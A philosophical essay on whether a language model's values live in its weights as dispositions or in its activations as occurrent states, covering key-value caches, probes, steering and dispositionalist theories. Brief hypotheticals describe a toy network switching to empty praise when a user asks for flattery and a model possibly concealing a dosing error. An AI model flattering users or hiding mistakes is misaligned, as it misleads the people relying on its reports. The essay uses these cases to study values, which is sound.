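# Dispositional and Occurrent Conceptions of a Neural Network's Values

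## Standing and occurrent attitudes, weights and activations

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that developers set by training it on examples. People often describe such networks, especially language models (the text-producing networks behind chatbots), as having values, such as honesty or the welfare of their users. This can mean that the network has a disposition, a tendency to favour honesty across many possible inputs, which exists even if those inputs never arrive. It can also mean that during a particular computation the network is in an internal state that represents honesty as good and helps to drive the output. Some writers instead attribute the values to the character whose lines a model produces, or to a single conversation.

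Suppose a language model would refuse an instruction to deceive a user, but it has received no such instruction and is adding 17 and 25. If a value is a disposition, the model values honesty even while it adds, because it still has the tendency to refuse. It probably doesn't if a value is an active internal state, because the addition requires no judgement about honesty. Giving the correct sum is not in itself an honest act, since a pocket calculator does the same and nobody considers it honest.

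Philosophers of mind faced much the same puzzle long before neural networks, in the case of people who are asleep.

### Belief and desire

Philosophers call a belief dispositional, or standing, when a person has it even while it is inactive. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) gives the example of his own belief that Paris is the capital of France, which he has even while he sleeps. An attitude is occurrent when it is active at that moment, as when someone judges that France has won more medals than Australia. Chalmers thinks "judgment" may be the better word for the active state, which would leave "belief" for the lasting one.

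The distinction rests on a more general one between dispositions and events. The Open University's *Dispositions versus occurrences* gives the example of a wine glass, which is brittle because it would shatter if something struck it hard enough. The glass is brittle even if it never shatters. Shattering is an occurrence, with a time and a duration. The molecular structure that makes the glass respond this way is the basis of the disposition. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), "Corina runs a six-minute mile" can be true while Corina is in bed, but only if there are conditions in which she would run one. Likewise, a model can have a disposition to refuse deception while it is doing arithmetic, but only if there are inputs on which it would refuse.

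Standing belief is often pictured as storage. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's description of this picture, a belief is a stored mental representation that becomes occurrent when something brings its content into working memory. One can accept this picture, and the standing/occurrent distinction, without accepting dispositionalism, the theory that believing something is nothing more than having the right dispositions.

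Storage does not fit every case, however. Most readers have never considered whether dogs are explosive, but the Open University counts the belief that they are not as one people already hold, since people pet dogs without a second thought. The Open Encyclopedia would describe a similar belief, that Ronald McDonald was not president of the United States, as held only "tacitly" by someone who has never considered it, meaning that it follows easily from other things the person believes. The disagreement is partly verbal, but it also involves a real question about what is stored. A model might refuse a form of deception unlike anything in its training, and the refusal alone would not show whether the model drew on something already stored or worked something out on the spot.

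Desires can also be standing or occurrent. An occurrent desire is one that is having some effect at the time. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Ben wants a new pair of skates for two or three months before he buys them, and his desire is a standing one for most of that time because it has no effect on what he thinks or does. Nora wants tea now and is likely to notice the desire and act on it, so hers is occurrent. People don't always act on their occurrent desires. Someone who gets up and makes breakfast while thinking longingly of bed still has an active desire to stay there. People can also be unaware of an occurrent desire. For example, a wish for a new inkstand might make someone clumsy enough to break the old one. An observer who looks only at the final action can therefore miss an occurrent desire.

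Some philosophers hold that only occurrent desires are real and that a standing desire is merely a disposition to produce them. The usual reply is that standing desires explain things. For example, a new tin of tea on her boyfriend's counter catches Nora's eye because she has a lasting interest in what teas are available, even though she was not thinking about tea when she walked in. The sceptic can answer that the explanation is whatever underlies the disposition, which need not be called a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that in ordinary thinking about the mind, the underlying thing simply is a desire. That is a fair point about people, but it carries less weight for neural networks, since ordinary thinking about the mind developed without them.

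### What a value adds to a desire

A person can want something without valuing it. In *Does valuing ice cream sandwiches make one a true gourmand and connoisseur* (forthcoming in *Inquiry*), Ke Zhang describes two customers in an ice cream shop who both judge ice cream sandwiches to be good and want the one they are eating. Peta wants hers because her friends have bet that she would eat one, and without the bet she would hardly ever buy one. Peter comes every Sunday for the same reasons that he thinks ice cream sandwiches are good, and he would be upset if his health forced him to stop. Zhang doubts that Peta's attitude amounts to valuing at all. A person can also judge something to be good without valuing it, like Zhang's music student, who learns to recognise the merits of death metal but decides that it isn't worth the headaches and stays away from the concerts.

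Persistence is one difference between Peter and Peta. In *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, Svavarsdóttir (2020) treats valuing as an attitude that grounds dispositions to act, feel and deliberate in certain ways, and these dispositions are stable across time and circumstances.

Other accounts stress endorsement, and *Do you believe in Deep Down?* (Jahn and Beck, 2023) collects several of them. For David Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, so a smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes the craving gone does not value smoking. Michael Bratman adds that the person must have a policy of treating that desire as a source of justified ends when deciding what to do.

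Samuel Scheffler's account, which Jahn and Beck also quote, is broader. In his view valuing something involves at least four elements:

- a belief that the thing is good or worthy
- a susceptibility to various emotions about it
- a disposition to regard those emotions as appropriate
- a disposition to treat certain facts about the thing as reasons for action when they are relevant

The last element is the easiest to apply to a language model. On this account, a model that values honesty not only produces true sentences but also counts it against a request that complying would mislead someone, even when it has reasons to comply. The two elements that concern emotion are harder to apply, and anyone who thinks them essential will doubt that present models value anything. A looser standard, which requires persistence, some form of endorsement and a role in weighing reasons, leaves that question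 open to investigation.

Persistence poses a difficulty for the idea of an occurrent value. A state that arises once, changes one choice and never recurs looks more like Peta's passing wish than like a value. The idea is more plausible if the same kind of state recurs whenever the same considerations do.

Jahn and Beck ask whether valuing consists in a set of dispositions or in a mental representation that causes them. This question is separate from the distinction between standing and occurrent attitudes. A representation can be stored in memory without being active, so someone who identifies values with representations can still believe in standing values.

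None of this presupposes that models are conscious. Some philosophers hold that every occurrent desire is part of conscious life, and on their view, attributing occurrent values to a network would assume that it is conscious. Here, though, "value" means a functional state that counts as a value because of what causes it and how it affects the system's choices. Whether a system with such states also feels anything is a separate question. Chalmers takes a similar approach with what he calls generalized propositional attitudes. His simplest case is a thermostat, which may have no beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense but plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal.

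### Weights, activations and the key-value cache

To ask where a model's values might be, we need to know how it works. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given "The cat sat on the", it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, presumably a high one to "mat" and a low one to "aardvark". Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe how the standard design, the transformer, does this. The model first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. At first, the vector for "cat" carries information only about that token. The vectors then pass through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention adds information from earlier tokens to a token's vector, so the vector for "sat" can come to reflect that a cat did the sitting. A small network then refines the result. After the last layer,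 the model uses the final token's vector to compute the probabilities for the next token.

One run from input to probabilities is called a forward pass. To write a sentence, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. During training, developers give the model the beginning of an existing text, compare its predictions with what comes next, and adjust the weights to make the right token more probable. In a later phase, people or other AI systems rate whole responses, and developers adjust the weights further to make the model produce the kind that earn high ratings. After training, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use. The activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, and they include all the vectors just described.

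A little notation makes it plain which of these changes when. Let x be the input, θ the weights and h(x; θ) the activations. A single artificial neuron with two inputs can serve as a miniature network:

h(x; θ) = max(0, θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂)

With weights θ = (2, −1), the input (3, 1) gives an activation of 5. With the same weights, the input (1, 3) gives 0, because the sum is −1 and the neuron replaces negative results with zero. Further training might change the weights to (1, 1), and both inputs would then give 4.

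The same relation holds in large models with billions of weights. While the model adds 17 and 25, x is the request for the sum. If the user had instead typed a request to mislead someone, x′, the same θ would have produced different activations, h(x′; θ), and these would have led to a refusal. The weights therefore determine how the model would respond to every possible input, or at least how probable each response would be, including inputs that nobody will ever type. But during the addition, the only activations that exist are the ones for the addition. Chalmers suggests in passing that weights encode a network's dispositional attitudes and activations encode its occurrent ones, though the notation alone does not establish that.

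Some activations persist after a forward pass ends. In each layer, self-attention computes a "key" vector and a "value" vector for every token. Later tokens use the key to find relevant material, and the value carries that material. ("Value" here is a technical term and has nothing to do with valuing.) Because tokens attend only to themselves and to earlier tokens, the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows. The software can therefore store them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. Later forward passes in the same conversation read from this cache.

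The cache thus outlasts a forward pass, but it belongs to one text, and a new conversation about something else starts without it. If the model computed something about a user's trustworthiness in the third sentence, a trace of that computation can still affect the thirtieth, even though no weights have changed.

### Fitted utilities, probes and steering

Researchers can study a model's values through its choices or through its activations. The simplest choice-based method is to offer the model pairs of options many times and record which one it picks. The results are revealed preferences, which are inferred from what the model chooses rather than what it reports about itself. A researcher can then look for fitted utilities, a set of numbers, one for each option, that predicts the choices.

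A common formula for the fit goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who proposed it in the 1920s for human judgements. It assumes that the appeal of an option fluctuates from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve around an average u with a spread s, and that the chooser takes whichever option has the greater appeal at the time. If the two fluctuations are independent, the probability of choosing A over B is

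P(A over B) = Φ( [u(A) − u(B)] / √[s(A)² + s(B)²] )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Let A be "admit the mistake", with a utility of 1.5, and B "hide the mistake", with a utility of 0.5, and let each spread squared be 0.5. The denominator is then 1, the fraction is 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84. The formula predicts that the model will admit the mistake in about 84 of 100 trials. With equal utilities the prediction would be 50.

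The predictions depend only on differences between utilities, so adding 10 to every utility would not change them. No assignment of utilities could fit a model that usually picked A over B, B over C and C over A, because A's utility would have to be both higher and lower than C's. Decision theorists have a related result that, if a person is minimally rational, a large enough set of their pairwise preferences determines how strong each preference is. The encyclopedia's entry on desire traces this result to von Neumann and Morgenstern.

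The same entry also gives the example of a parent who may be readier to act for a child's welfare when cheerful and wide awake than when sad or sleepy, without wanting the child's welfare any more or less. Choice frequencies can likewise vary for reasons that have little to do with how much the chooser values the options, and a utility fitted to those frequencies reflects that variation too.

Researchers use probes to look inside a network. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict some property from a model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a coefficient and adds up the results. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss at length the example of Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the rules or the board. Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict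 from the activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that the activations might record only the moves of an Othello game, and that a sufficiently clever probe might learn the rules itself and reconstruct the board from that record. Similarly, a probe that predicts how good or bad an outcome is might be detecting the subject of the text instead of any evaluation by the model.

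Researchers can test whether a model uses the information in its activations by intervening on them. In Goldstein and Levinstein's simplified illustration, one coordinate of a vector is 1 when a square is black, 0 when it is empty and −1 when it is white. A researcher changes the 1 to −1 and lets the forward pass continue. If the model's next moves suit a board on which that square is white, this is strong evidence that the model itself uses the coordinate to track the board.

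Steering applies the same idea to a direction in the space of activations. The researcher picks a vector v, often the average difference between a model's activations on two contrasting sets of texts, such as honest and deceptive answers. During a forward pass, the researcher replaces the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the change, and observes how the output changes. The weights don't change, so the effect ends with the intervention, except for what remains in the cache or in the text already written. A change in behaviour shows that the direction can influence the model's choices. It is weaker evidence that the model relies on that direction without steering, particularly if α is large enough to move the activations well outside their normal range.

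## The proposal that weights hold standing values and activations hold occurrent ones

In only two parenthetical remarks in his paper, Chalmers suggests that standing attitudes are in the weights and occurrent ones in the activations, and he adds that desires divide in the same way as beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly say in a footnote to their 2024 preprint that the weights store dispositional representations, while occurrent representations appear in the activations that a prompt produces. The footnote remains in the version published in the journal *Philosophy of AI* in 2026. Neither paper argues for this account at any length or applies it to values, but it is easy to extend. A model's standing value of honesty would be something in its weights, and its occurrent value of honesty would be something in its activations while it decides whether to deceive someone.

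The proposal is attractive because weights persist while activations are temporary, much as a person's belief about Paris outlasts any particular thought about Paris. Some experimental evidence supports the part about weights. Chalmers describes how Meng and colleagues traced a language model's answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to one of its middle layers. Researchers can retrain that layer so that the model answers "Rome", and the altered model will then also advise people to fly to Rome to see the tower. Changing the weights has changed something like a standing belief, although a patchy one, since the altered model does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

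### A worked example

A very small network makes the proposal easier to test. It gives each option a score and picks the option with the higher one. Let h be the amount of honesty an option involves and p how pleasing the user will find it. The context is c, which is 0 in an ordinary conversation and 1 if the user began by asking for flattery. Suppose that earlier layers have already worked out these three numbers from the text. The score is

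u = 2h + p − 3·ReLU(h + c − 1)

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The weights are the fixed numbers: the 2, the 1 in front of p, the −3, and those inside the brackets. Everything that depends on the input is an activation, including h, p, c and the output of the ReLU.

A user has written a bad poem and asks for an opinion. Option A is frank criticism (h = 1, p = 0) and option B is empty praise (h = 0, p = 1).

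| Context | Option | 2h | p | 3·ReLU(h + c − 1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | A, frank criticism | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| c = 0 | B, empty praise | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c = 1 | A, frank criticism | 2 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| c = 1 | B, empty praise | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The network criticises the poem in an ordinary conversation and praises it after a request for flattery. For intermediate values of c, A scores 2 − 3c and B scores 1, so the choice changes at c = 1/3.

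Suppose the user asks only whether to set the title in bold or italics. Neither option involves honesty, so h is 0 for both, the ReLU gives 0 in either context, and each score is p. The weight of 2 is unchanged but multiplies zero. According to the mapping, the network still has honesty as a standing value but not as an occurrent one. We would naturally say the same of a model that is adding 17 and 25.

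The case of the flattered poet is harder to describe, because two descriptions fit the same arithmetic. When c = 1, the honesty of option A still adds 2 to its score, and the other term subtracts 3. On the first description, the network's value of honesty is active but outweighed, like a person's wish to stay in bed when they get up to make breakfast. On the second, each unit of honesty now lowers the score by 1, so the network counts honesty against an option in this context. Someone who looked only at the weight of 2 would miss the second description.

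### Beliefs that a model cannot revise

Goldstein and Levinstein use the mapping to answer an argument that no system with fixed weights has beliefs. The argument comes from the philosopher Grace Helton, who starts *The Revisability View of Belief* from the premises that rationality requires people to revise a belief when strong evidence against it is available to them, and that rationality cannot require the impossible. It follows that a state that its owner could never revise in response to evidence is not a belief, though it might be an assumption or a pretence. Developers freeze a model's weights after training, so a sceptic can conclude that the model no longer has any beliefs.

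Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do learn after training, within a conversation. A model that reads the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi before a question about Marie Curie's often answers better than one given only the question. They also cite Xie and colleagues, who compared the language model GPT-2 with an ideal reasoner that updates its probabilities by the rules of probability theory. GPT-2 learned quickly from examples, as the ideal reasoner would, and improved as it saw more. The model loses what it has learned when the conversation ends, but people forget things too. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore suggest that even if Helton is right, a model could have occurrent beliefs in its activations, while the unchanging representations in its weights guide its behaviour without being beliefs.

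This reply depends heavily on what a system is able to do. Helton intends her argument to cover both standing and occurrent beliefs, and she counts a state as revisable if it would change in some possible situation in which the subject's psychological mechanisms stay the same. For a machine, these would be the mechanisms typical of machines of its kind. The weights are revisable if further training is one of these mechanisms, but not if a model's psychology consists only of forward passes. Training is hard to classify because developers impose it from outside, yet it adjusts the weights in response to information.

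New evidence affects only the activations of later tokens and leaves the cached activations of earlier tokens unchanged. This still seems close enough to revision, since a person who changes their mind also makes a new judgement rather than altering the old one.

The argument has less force for values than for beliefs. Helton is concerned with states that treat something as being the case, and she contrasts them with desires, which treat something as to be brought about. Evidence could show that honesty doesn't help users, but it is hard to see what evidence would contradict simply wanting to be honest with them. Frozen weights therefore count against a model's having standing values only to the extent that valuing something includes believing that it is good, as it does on Scheffler's account.

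### Weights and the dispositions they ground

Weights seem to be the basis of a disposition rather than the disposition itself, as the wine glass's molecular structure is the basis of its fragility. They are also only part of that basis. A file of weights can't produce a refusal or any other answer without the network's architecture and software to run it, and the software's method of picking a token from the model's probabilities affects what the model does.

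Different weights can produce the same tendency to choose, as the small network shows. Since 3·ReLU(h + c − 1) always equals ReLU(3h + 3c − 3), one can build a second network by tripling the weights and bias inside the brackets and changing the weight outside them from −3 to −1. The two networks give the same score to every option in every context. If valuing honesty consists in a pattern of choice, they value it equally, even though their weights differ.

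Whether a disposition and its basis are two different things depends on how one counts states, as Alston (1971) points out in *Dispositions and Occurrences*. If every predicate with a different meaning picks out a different state, then a window's fragility and its crystal structure are different states. Alston prefers to count by causes, so that two descriptions pick out the same state if what they describe makes exactly the same contribution to everything the object might do or undergo. By that test, the window's fragility is its crystal structure, and a belief is whatever brain structure underlies the dispositions that go with it. Alston claims that this is a reasonable way to count, but not that he has proved it is the best.

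Alston's test gives a mixed result when applied to networks. Suppose a researcher steers both versions of the small network by adding 1 to the output of the ReLU. The first network's score falls by 3 and the second's by 1. The two sets of weights therefore make different contributions if such interventions count among the things that might happen to a network. The weights are identical with the network's dispositions only if those dispositions include how it would respond to steering, and not just which options it would choose. A large model's weights also ground its ability to add, translate and write sonnets, so a value of honesty could at most be identical with some aspect of the weights, and it remains an open question whether any such aspect can be separated from the rest.

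### Dispositions that arise during a conversation

The claim that activations hold occurrent values has a similar problem, because activations can ground dispositions too. Suppose the user asks for flattery, and then asks about bold and italics. The second question doesn't involve honesty, but the network still has c = 1 stored and would praise the bad poem if the user brought it up. Before the request for flattery, it would have criticised the poem. The weights are the same throughout, so the difference must lie in what the network has stored from the conversation. In a real language model, that would be the key-value cache.

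Experiments with the Ultimatum Game provide a real case in which what a model had already done altered what it was disposed to do next. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. Goldstein and Levinstein quote a finding by Mei and colleagues that ChatGPT-3 tended to make higher offers as proposer if it had already played the responder. ChatGPT-4's offers did not change in this way, but it asked for a smaller share as responder if it had previously been the proposer.

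A defender of the mapping can answer that the weights fixed all of this in advance. Given those weights, the model will offer one amount after playing the responder and another otherwise. On this view, its only real disposition is the conditional one, and the conversation just determines whether the condition is met. This answer is correct but incomplete. The cache depends only on the weights and the earlier text, so the software could discard and recompute it.

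But the same reasoning would rule out many ordinary dispositions. Stout (2022), in *Dormant and active emotional states*, distinguishes being angry from being irascible. An irascible person is disposed to become angry, while an angry person is already disposed to shout, sulk or slam doors. The anger is still a disposition in its own right, even though the person's irascibility, together with an insult, explains it. Similarly, a model's weights can dispose it to acquire a preference for flattery when a user asks for flattery. Once it has acquired that preference, its weights and cache together dispose it to flatter.

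Stout also gives an example of a disposition that comes and goes quickly. When someone closes the switch in a circuit with a battery and a bulb, the circuit acquires a disposition to carry current, and the bulb lights up at the same moment. If the battery runs down, the closed circuit still has the disposition even though no current flows, and it loses the disposition when someone opens the switch. Much like closing the switch, an instruction in a prompt can give the model a new disposition, which the model may express in the very next token or never have occasion to express.

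### Whether an active state is still a disposition

The mapping assumes that a state is either dispositional or occurrent. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle made that contrast central to the philosophy of mind. He held that calling someone irritable describes what that person would do if provoked, not anything that goes on inside them. Ryle concluded that inclinations and moods are not occurrences.

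Alston thinks this confuses a point about words with a point about the things they describe. A word such as "fragile" may specify only how something would respond, but the state it refers to can have other features. People could once have understood electric current only as whatever shocks a finger that touches the wire, and the current might still have turned out to be a stream of particles.

Alston argues that a disposition can even be an occurrence if it is brief. For example, a tennis player's keeping her mind on a stroke may consist entirely in being ready to respond in certain ways while the stroke lasts. It would still be something that happens, just as a flash of light is, even if the light is perfectly steady while it lasts.

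Stout goes further, using the example of a father whose son has crashed his car. The father is still angry with his son while he calmly feeds the cat, and later he jumps up and down on his hat in a rage. Stout thinks there is only one anger, which was dormant and is now active, whereas many philosophers would say that the standing anger has produced a second, occurrent one. A copper wire is likewise conductive in exactly the same sense before and while it carries a current. An active state can also fail to show in behaviour because something counteracts it, as when a car's engine races but a brick wall stops the car from moving.

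Stout's targets include Gary Bartlett's 2018 analysis of occurrent states. As Stout reports it, Bartlett takes occurrent states to be active states and treats them as processes, which consist in the fluctuation of certain properties. On this analysis, no state can be both occurrent and dispositional. Stout replies that Bartlett moves from the harmless idea that a thing is active when it is changing to the different idea that its active state is the change itself. For Stout, the father's jumping is a display of his anger and not the anger itself.

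If Stout is right, the small network's valuing of honesty is a single disposition. When the poem comes up, the computation in which honesty adds 2 to option A's score is that disposition being manifested, not a second state of valuing honesty. In 1970 Alvin Goldman had taken the contrary view, that standing wants affect action only by being manifested in occurrent wants. Networks fit Goldman's claim in one respect, because weights can affect the output only through activations. Stout could accept that weights act this way and still deny that the process involves a further want.

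The dispute matters for Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that a model might have occurrent beliefs without dispositional ones. Stout defends his view mainly for emotions but says it also holds for beliefs and desires, and on his view an active belief must manifest a disposition. Goldstein and Levinstein could still appeal to a short-lived disposition, like the circuit's, which the model has only while the cache holds the relevant activations.

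The cache is a problem for the mapping whichever of these philosophers is right. Suppose that a user asks for flattery and then spends an hour converting recipes to grams. The stored activations from the request remain unchanged in the cache and may have no noticeable effect on the conversions. They last too long to be occurrences in Alston's sense, lack the fluctuation Bartlett requires, and are not part of a disposition that is currently showing itself. Although they are activations, they seem no more occurrent than the father's anger while he feeds the cat.

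### Counting standing attitudes

If the weights hold a model's standing attitudes, one might want to list them. Chalmers proposes something similar called thought logging, in which a system would take the computational facts about an AI and record its beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. In his simplest example, the log of a chess program contains the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and finally the move.

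However, a full log may be impossible, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France would also agree that either Paris is the capital of France or it is raining in Tokyo. The same problem arises for values. A model that prefers to give a customer an honest reply presumably also prefers to give an honest reply to a customer named Ruth on a Tuesday.

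Chalmers mentions three remedies. The log could include only occurrent attitudes, only the most significant attitudes on some scale, or only those that meet a criterion someone searches for. The first has a serious drawback for a study of values. While the small network chose between bold and italics, its log would contain nothing about honesty, so it would look just like the log of a network with no preference for honesty. The other two allow the log to include standing attitudes, but someone has to choose the scale or the criterion.

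Some readers of the paper objected that Chalmers takes no account of the work needed to make a standing attitude active. Two networks might both answer "yes" when asked whether "p or q" is true. One has stored p, looks it up, and applies some general-purpose logic. The other has stored "p or q" itself. A log of beliefs would contain the same entry for both, but if a developer edited the weights to remove p, the first would stop assenting to "p or q" while the second might still assent.

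One could repair the proposal by counting only attitudes that a system can activate with less than a certain amount of computation. The objection's proponent was unenthusiastic about this repair, arguing that a description of the network's circuits would then provide everything useful. That seems too pessimistic for values. Even to someone who doesn't know the circuits, it can matter in practice whether a concern for honesty shapes an answer within a single forward pass or appears only after the model has written three pages of reasoning.

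A system can have infinitely many attitudes without unlimited storage. Alston observes that a window pane would shatter slightly differently for each possible force and angle of impact, and that one crystal structure accounts for all of them. Similarly, he argues that someone who believes a plane leaves for Paris at 11:30 might board it or plant a bomb on it, depending on what else they want and believe, without needing a separate inner state for each possibility. The small network also ranks infinitely many pairs of options with a handful of weights.

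The endless list does show that a system doesn't already believe or prefer everything it would come to believe or prefer. The philosopher Robert Audi drew this distinction in 1994, between dispositional beliefs and dispositions to believe. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, illustrates it with the number 112. A number is divisible by 3 only if its digits add up to a multiple of 3, and the digits of 112 add up to 4. Most people who know the rule could work out in a moment that 112 is not divisible by 3, but until they do, they are only disposed to believe it. Schwitzgebel adds that the border between the two is fuzzy.

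Schwitzgebel also doubts that there is a sharp line between the beliefs people store and those they could quickly derive. Someone who knows there is beer in her fridge would readily agree to perhaps a billion slightly different propositions about it. Nothing in cognitive science shows which of them she has stored, and Schwitzgebel finds it hard to see how anyone could test for this. The prospects for testing are better in networks, where researchers can inspect and edit the weights, but they may find that networks don't store discrete items either.

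Audi's distinction matters even more for values than for beliefs, because a prompt can easily change what a language model values. In an ordinary conversation, the small network doesn't prefer empty praise, but it is disposed to start preferring it if the user asks for flattery. Without the distinction, a model's weights would hold every value that some prompt could induce, including the values of saints and villains whom the model can imitate. The distinction separates the values a model has when a conversation begins from those it is only disposed to acquire. It will not always be clear whether a prompt has brought out a value the model already had or given it a new one.

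### A revised version of the mapping

The mapping still holds as a claim about where to look for each kind of value, but a more careful version adds to the weights θ the contents k of the key-value cache at some point in a conversation. Given the architecture and software, θ and k together determine the probability of each possible response to any text x that might come next. A standing value at that point is a pattern in these responses across many different x, or whatever in θ and k produces the pattern. Occurrent values, if there are any, belong to the activations that the model computes for the x it actually receives, but only to those that represent something as good or bad and help determine the response.

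Under the revised version, two copies of a model with the same weights can have different standing values if one is in a conversation that has changed what it would do. The revised version also allows for values that depend on the weights in a stronger sense, as patterns that persist across nearly all the conversations the model is likely to have. The small network favours honesty over pleasingness in this stronger sense if requests for flattery are rare. This is much less clear if half of its users begin by asking for flattery, even though its weights are the same.

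## The case for values as dispositions

Under the revised mapping, a standing value can be either a pattern of responses or whatever produces that pattern. Dispositionalists identify the value with the pattern. They hold that a model values honesty if it would respond in the right ways across a wide enough range of situations, and that valuing honesty involves nothing more.

### Ryle, Stalnaker and the role of belief

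In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle argues that when we say a man boasted from vanity, we are placing the boast in a pattern: whenever the man sees a chance to win other people's admiration and envy, he does whatever he thinks will win them. Ryle doesn't think we are saying that a feeling of vanity caused the boast. Critics object that someone can boast from vanity once without being a vain person. That is a good objection to Ryle's account of motives, but it does little to weaken a dispositional account of values, since values, unlike passing wishes, have to persist.

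Ryle's pattern includes what the man thinks will win admiration, so it describes his desires partly in terms of his beliefs. In 1984, Robert Stalnaker defined desire and belief in terms of each other, in a passage that *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes. On his account, to desire P is to be disposed to act in ways that would help make P true if one's beliefs were correct. To believe P is to be disposed to act in ways that would help one get what one wants if P and one's other beliefs were true.

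Since each definition relies on the other, no single action shows what a system wants. Suppose a model tells a forager that a death cap is safe to eat. This answer is compatible with wanting to keep the forager safe if the model has mistaken the mushroom for an edible species, but not if it has identified the mushroom correctly. An observer would have to find out what else the model would do, such as whether it would also call the mushroom edible in a quiz, where nobody would eat it.

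### Narrow and wide dispositionalism

Dispositionalists disagree about which dispositions matter. Behavioural dispositions are tendencies to act, including by speaking or writing. Cognitive dispositions are tendencies to enter other mental states, for example by drawing a conclusion or forming a plan. Phenomenal dispositions are tendencies to have conscious experiences, such as a pang of guilt after a lie. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call a theory narrow if it leaves out phenomenal dispositions and wide if it includes them.

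Stalnaker's theory is narrow and requires little of a system for it to have beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that even a simple program trained by reward would have beliefs on this theory, provided that it responded to changes in its surroundings in ways that promoted its goals. Their main example is more elaborate and comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023 and populated with language agents. Each agent combined a language model with text files of its observations, plans and goals. One agent's goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into its plans. Little other than that goal connects these conversations.

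A language model without memory files loses what it learned in a conversation once the conversation ends. This matters less for values than for a task like planning a party, since training may have given the model the same tendencies in every conversation. The model could therefore have values under a narrow dispositional theory just by having the right pattern of responses.

Nobody knows whether a neural network could be conscious, so nobody knows whether it could satisfy a wide theory. According to one wide theory, the hedonic theory of desire, an agent desires something only if it is disposed to feel pleasure when that thing seems to come about. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt this. They find it conceivable that someone might act purely from duty and take no pleasure in it. They also suggest that if aliens visited, we could know that the aliens had beliefs and desires without knowing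 whether they were conscious.

### Schwitzgebel's superficialism

Schwitzgebel holds a wide theory, but he has worked out what a narrower one would imply for language models. *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* compares beliefs to personality traits. Extraverts have brains that make them sociable, but being an extravert consists in having the sociable tendencies, so anything with exactly the same tendencies would be equally extraverted. Schwitzgebel says the same of believing that your children's happiness is more important than their grades, which is close to a value.

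Schwitzgebel's running example is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. He imagines an alien that recoils from an advertisement for a pair, would never buy them except as a joke, and thinks less of anyone who wears them. He expects most people to agree that the alien finds them hideous, however strange its insides are. A creature with a brain very like ours but none of these tendencies would lack the belief.

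For systems that may not be conscious, Schwitzgebel introduces "belief\*", which requires only the behavioural dispositions and the cognitive ones that can be defined through them. A language model believes\* that P if it

- consistently says so when asked
- relies on P when P bears on something else it is writing
- rarely denies P or claims not to know
- draws the obvious consequences when they matter
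- goes on doing all this until it meets evidence against P.

One could define valuing\* in the same way. A model would value\* honesty if it endorsed honesty when asked, usually told the truth even when a falsehood would be more welcome, treated the risk of misleading someone as a reason against a plan, and still did these things when a user rephrased the question.

In 2025 Schwitzgebel thought that models believed\* some common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, but fell short of belief\* on many other topics. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes rated waffles above eggs, sometimes rated eggs higher, and sometimes declined to choose. When asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered iron, then gave reasoning that led to cobalt. Much stronger models have since replaced both.

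### The argument applied to values

The case for treating values as dispositions starts from the fact that a model keeps its values when it is not using them. A model that values honesty, for example, still values it while adding two numbers. This rules out the view that values are purely occurrent, but it does not by itself favour dispositions over stored representations, which would also persist during the addition.

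Values also explain choices in very different situations. Suppose a model admits that it never ran a test, refuses to write a fake review and tells a novelist that her plot has a hole in it. If we say that it values honesty, we connect these choices and also expect it to tell a customer that they have been overcharged. One might object that a tendency cannot explain its own instances, just as it doesn't help to say that a pill causes sleep because it has the power to cause sleep. Schwitzgebel points out that people explain things by dispositions all the time, as when they say that a glass broke because it was fragile. This tells us that the blow need not have been hard. Learning that the model refused to write the fake review because of a broad tendency, rather than a narrow rule about reviews, is informative in the same way.

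The last step is Schwitzgebel's argument that we care what others believe because we care what they would do, feel and infer. He imagines two friends, Trina and Jordan, who have the same dispositions concerning plaid dungarees but different inner workings, so that Trina believes the dungarees are hideous while Jordan only "schmelieves" it. We would soon want a word for what the two have in common, and we would apply it to new acquaintances without asking about their inner workings. Similarly, a hospital choosing a language model wants to know whether the model would conceal a dosing error, and two models that would behave alike in every possible situation are equally safe to install.

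This is the most persuasive part of the argument, but the model's inner workings are still important. The hospital cannot observe the model in every possible situation, so it has good reason to look inside the model for evidence of what it would do. A dispositionalist can accept this, because the inner workings can be evidence of a value without being part of it.

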